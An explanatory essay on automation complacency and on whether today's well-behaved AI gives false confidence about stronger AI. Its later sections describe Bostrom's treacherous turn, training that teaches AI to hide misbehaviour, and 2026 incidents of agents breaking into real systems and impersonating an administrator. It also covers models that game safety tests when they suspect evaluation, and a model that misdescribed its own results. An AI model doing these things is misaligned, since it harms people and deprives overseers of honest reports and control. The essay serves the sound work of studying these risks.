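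In a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2020), which Green describes, people supervising an automated car that failed to detect some pedestrians stayed alert and avoided collisions. They then supervised a car that braked for every pedestrian until the final trial, when it failed and most of them hit the pedestrian. The share of failures that the supervisors missed rose from very low to more than half, which is the kind of increase a true valley requires. However, the study measured collisions per failure, and a car that hardly ever fails may still have fewer collisions per mile.

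Evidence on driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars has the same gap. Dell'Acqua cites an investigation by US regulators into a series of crashes, some fatal, involving Tesla's Autopilot. A list of crashes omits the failures that drivers corrected and the crashes that the system prevented. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away more often with partial automation, but this is evidence about the miss rate at most.

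Crash data from driverless taxis don't show whether accidents rise as a supervised system becomes more reliable. These taxis have nobody at the wheel to catch mistakes, so the miss rate is 100% and the accident rate equals the failure rate. If they crash less often than human drivers, they are past the valley, but accidents may still have risen on the way there. Comparing them with supervised cars doesn't isolate the effect of supervision either, because the two differ in software, sensors and the roads they use.

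### Ways out of the valley

Koopman and Osyk recommended stricter supervision as a test car matures. They warned that it is intuitive but dangerously wrong to relax supervision because the car has improved, while its failures are going from frequent to infrequent. Uber made that mistake when it cut from two safety drivers per car to one.

Stricter supervision becomes expensive, however, partly because supervisors need practice. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), a model of how people keep the skill to work without AI, the share of cases that they must handle themselves is

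γ / (φf + γ)

where φ is the rate at which they gain skill from the AI's failures and γ is the rate at which skill fades. If the two rates are equal, people must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails in 10% of them, and 99% when it fails in 1%. At that point the AI saves hardly any work. The result is so extreme because the basic model assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If those cases taught them just as much, the required share would be 50% at any failure rate.

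Planted errors are a cheaper way to keep people checking. Yin and colleagues propose that employers insert known mistakes into a small fraction of an AI's output and pay a bonus for each one that a worker corrects. The worker's incentive then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, however rare the AI's own errors become. The miss rate in the accident-rate formula therefore stays constant as failures become rarer, so accidents fall in proportion to failures. Yin and colleagues calculated workers' effort from a formula rather than observing real people, so the method still needs a practical test. It also suits documents and images much better than cars, because planting driving errors would be dangerous.

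*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses which varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.

Another option is to remove the supervisor. This makes sense if the machine does better alone than with a person, as in the recruitment experiment. It makes less sense for the 99.99% car, where even a drowsy driver prevents some crashes, as long as they don't cause others by grabbing the wheel needlessly. Supervision can also be removed for only some cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the study was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.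 This depends on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, so it would not help with a car that confidently drives towards a cliff.

Dell'Acqua suggests that deliberately using a less accurate AI may sometimes maximise joint performance, though he prefers AI designed to keep people engaged over AI that is simply worse. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a more promising version from Alex Moehring's research on radiologists. An AI trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have may be slightly less accurate by itself but more useful to the team, because the radiologist no longer counts the same evidence twice. The team benefits from the added information, and the AI's extra errors are only a side effect.

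Making a machine fail more often to keep people alert is much harder to justify. Replacing the 99.99% car with the 99% car would reduce accidents only if it cut the driver's miss rate more than 100-fold. The change would certainly cause more failures, and its benefit is doubtful. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application with the weaker AI, but their one-point advantage in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

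## Does the good behaviour of today's AI create false confidence about stronger AI?

It can, but the leading AI companies became less confident during 2026, after their AI agents broke into real computer systems. A good track record is less reassuring when the system or its circumstances change. Even when neither changes, it is weak evidence about rare failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate *f* and its trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which a run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening. For small *f*, this works out at

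f ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After sixty safe days, the failure rate could still be as high as 5% a day, 500 times that of Yudkowsky's 99.99% reliable car. Showing that a car fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe days, or 82 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to fatal crashes. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the 3/*n* rule, that record ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

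Prior knowledge can raise or lower the distance a road test must cover. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) considers engineers who are already 90% sure that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, 69 million miles without a death would make them 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human. Engineers who start out only 10% sure would need 476 million miles, because the test must cut the odds against the car being as safe as a human 171-fold, rather than roughly in half. Engineers need separate evidence for the initial 90% confidence, such as checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car.

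These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers update its software during testing. Zhao and colleagues note that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. They also warn against treating fewer driver takeovers as proof of safety, because better software probably makes drivers worse at stepping in when they should.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a change that a track record might not reveal. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagined a future in which driverless trucks and military drones occasionally kill people by mistake. Engineers make the machines smarter, and accidents decline. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer.

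Researchers then develop a more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves better and better as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects faces a history of false alarms, a clear trend towards safety, industries with a lot to lose, and excellent test results. The researchers release the AI, and the outcome is disastrous.

Bostrom called the reversal a *treacherous turn*. A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it starts to pursue its own goals without warning. In the simplest version, the AI behaves well to survive until it can win. Bostrom also described an AI that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers think they have learned something and trust the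 next system more.

In another version, the AI does not deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and initially the only way to do so is to give helpful answers and make money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong earlier, because the AI's helpfulness was sincere.

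Yudkowsky's car example differs from Bostrom's scenario in two ways. First, the car fails at random, so a careful driver who kept records for years could learn the true failure rate. Bostrom's AI fails only when it is powerful enough, which never happens in the sandbox, so more tests of the weak AI do not help. Second, the driver's mistake is to stop watching, whereas Bostrom's researchers may watch closely throughout and still draw the wrong conclusion.

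Deception weakens the evidence further. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is hiding hostile aims. If a hostile AI would pass every test just as a harmless one would, the chance is still 10% after a million clean tests. But if a hostile AI would reveal its aims in 1% of tests, 300 clean tests would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. Much of the disagreement about today's AI is over whether a dangerous system would make visible mistakes while people could still correct it.

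### Problems that only seem to be fixed

Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, by Holden Karnofsky, tells a similar story based on how companies train AI. In it, early customer-service systems give false information or insult people. Companies penalise this behaviour in training, and complaints fall. More advanced systems later fake research data, steal money or manipulate the people who train them. Companies respond with more training of the same kind, and known incidents fall again.

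In Karnofsky's story, training has taught the AIs to avoid getting caught. If people catch 80 of 100 cases of misbehaviour before training and eight of 100 afterwards, the number of recorded cases falls by 90% even though the AI misbehaves as often as before. One character points to a chart of falling incidents and predicts that a big enough model will cause no incidents at all.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why a test could mislead. The "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who concealed his drug use for years, is that good behaviour looks much like well-hidden bad behaviour. The "King Lear problem" is that an AI's behaviour while it has no power over people does not show how it will act once it does. The "lab mice problem" is that today's systems may lack the abilities, such as skilled deception, that researchers most need to study.

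Karnofsky offers the story more as an aid to imagination than as an argument. Training might really remove the bad behaviour, and the incident count would fall in that case too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need another source of evidence, such as a reliable way to read what is happening inside the AI.

### Could safety measures make things worse?

In *AI Safety*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further and argue that successful safety work may itself be dangerous. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk. A kind bystander should refuse, because the chalk would improve her grip, and she would climb higher and fall further.

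The argument for AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur, where "failure" means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose failure is certain without safety measures, and a later failure would be 100 times as harmful as an early one. Measures that cut the chance of ever failing to below 1% would then be worth having, but measures that cut it only to 10% would increase the expected harm tenfold. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up, because it depends on fallible people and devices and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage. These are grounds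 for pessimism, but they don't establish that failure is certain.

Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, so the argument for chalk still fails when the climber makes repeated attempts. But their definition of failure requires 10,000 deaths, which excludes almost everything engineers learn from in practice, such as a chatbot that lies or an agent that breaks into a website. The climber analogy holds if repairing such faults removes only the visible symptom, but a repair that removes the cause of a later disaster does more than chalk would.

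### Are language models good evidence?

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in the GPT-4 era that the behaviour of language models should make people more optimistic. Many people had expected it to be hard to build a general AI that does what its users intend, but language models largely did what users intended. Barnett agreed that safe driverless cars would prove little, because cars are narrow systems. Language models, however, are general enough to explain what would happen if someone switched them off, and this knowledge did not by itself give them a drive to prevent it. Barnett did not think they were pretending to be helpful as part of a plan to take over, but did not claim that the problem was solved.

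A critic replied that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from weak systems, so both sides expected what they were seeing. Like the AI that wants to please its sponsor, the models might be sincere but have slightly wrong values that would become dangerous only at a higher level of intelligence. They were also poor at pursuing long-term goals, the ability that worried Bostrom. But the critic had become more hopeful too, because AI had acquired general knowledge before it became good at acting independently, which gave researchers time to study it.

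Barnett predicted that models would become much more independent over the next few years while remaining about as easy to correct. The critic doubted that any test could show which of them was right before it was too late.

Yudkowsky does not expect success with weak AI systems to carry over to stronger ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that many of the problems of controlling a superintelligence will not appear naturally while AI is too weak to be dangerous, and that people must succeed on their first critical attempt because they may not survive to make another. Unlike the car example, this argument does not depend on people relaxing, since even those who stayed alert would have no chance to practise on the failure that mattered.

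In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These events support their view that AI is hard to control, but also count against the simplest version of the treacherous turn, in which a weak AI gives no sign of trouble.

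### What the 2026 incidents revealed

Some of the misbehaviour happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

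*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covers further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026.

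These cases weaken Barnett's claim that models simply do what people want, but they do not show that models have a long-term plan to seize power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents and AISI's to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The incidents also lend some support to the view that using AI exposes its faults while people can still correct them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. AISI resumed most of its testing within two months of reporting the incident. However, these changes improve containment but do not change the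 model's own tendencies, and a stronger model might defeat the same barriers.

Correction also depends on people noticing the fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfigured test connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It discovered the fourth in August, seven months after it happened.

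A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Putting 481 million into the 3/*n* formula would be wrong, because many of those transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in, and the search could have missed some that did.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are a poor guide to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from Bostrom's story. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure substantially improved its behaviour if the description was correct and substantially worsened it if the description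 was wrong.

A small experiment found a more worrying pattern, in which a newer model cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

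The author also came close to the kind of false confidence Karnofsky describes. On most tasks in a wider set, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that Anthropic seemed to have solved the problem, and the few recorded cases looked like grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

Models from more developers are also learning to recognise tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. If a model can recognise tests, a clean test record is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even if it has no hostile aims.

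### Has confidence outrun the evidence?

Anthropic's published risk ratings have become more cautious. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

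Anthropic still relies partly on its experience with earlier models, which its *Risk Report* (2026) gives as one of four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The same report acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make this experience a poor guide.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training for good behaviour. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher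 risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their record is little reason to trust stronger ones. The reviewers' judgement therefore supports Bostrom's warning about extrapolation, though it is not evidence that any current model is planning a treacherous turn.

METR has raised similar doubts about Anthropic's assessments of the risk from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In both cases Anthropic seems to have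 been more confident than its evidence justified, even if its estimate of the risk was right.

A clearer lapse appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were best explained by misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

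Other statements suggest alarm more than complacency. Moon reports OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both said after the incidents that they had slowed some training to improve safety. Not all researchers were confident before the incidents, either. Cappelen and colleagues cite a survey reported in 2023 in which 36% of AI researchers at least weakly agreed that AI could cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war within a century.

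These sources concern companies and researchers, not the public. People's willingness to use a chatbot doesn't show whether they would trust a far more powerful successor. It is also hard to judge how overconfident the companies are, if they are at all. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control, and that models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to do well on those tests.
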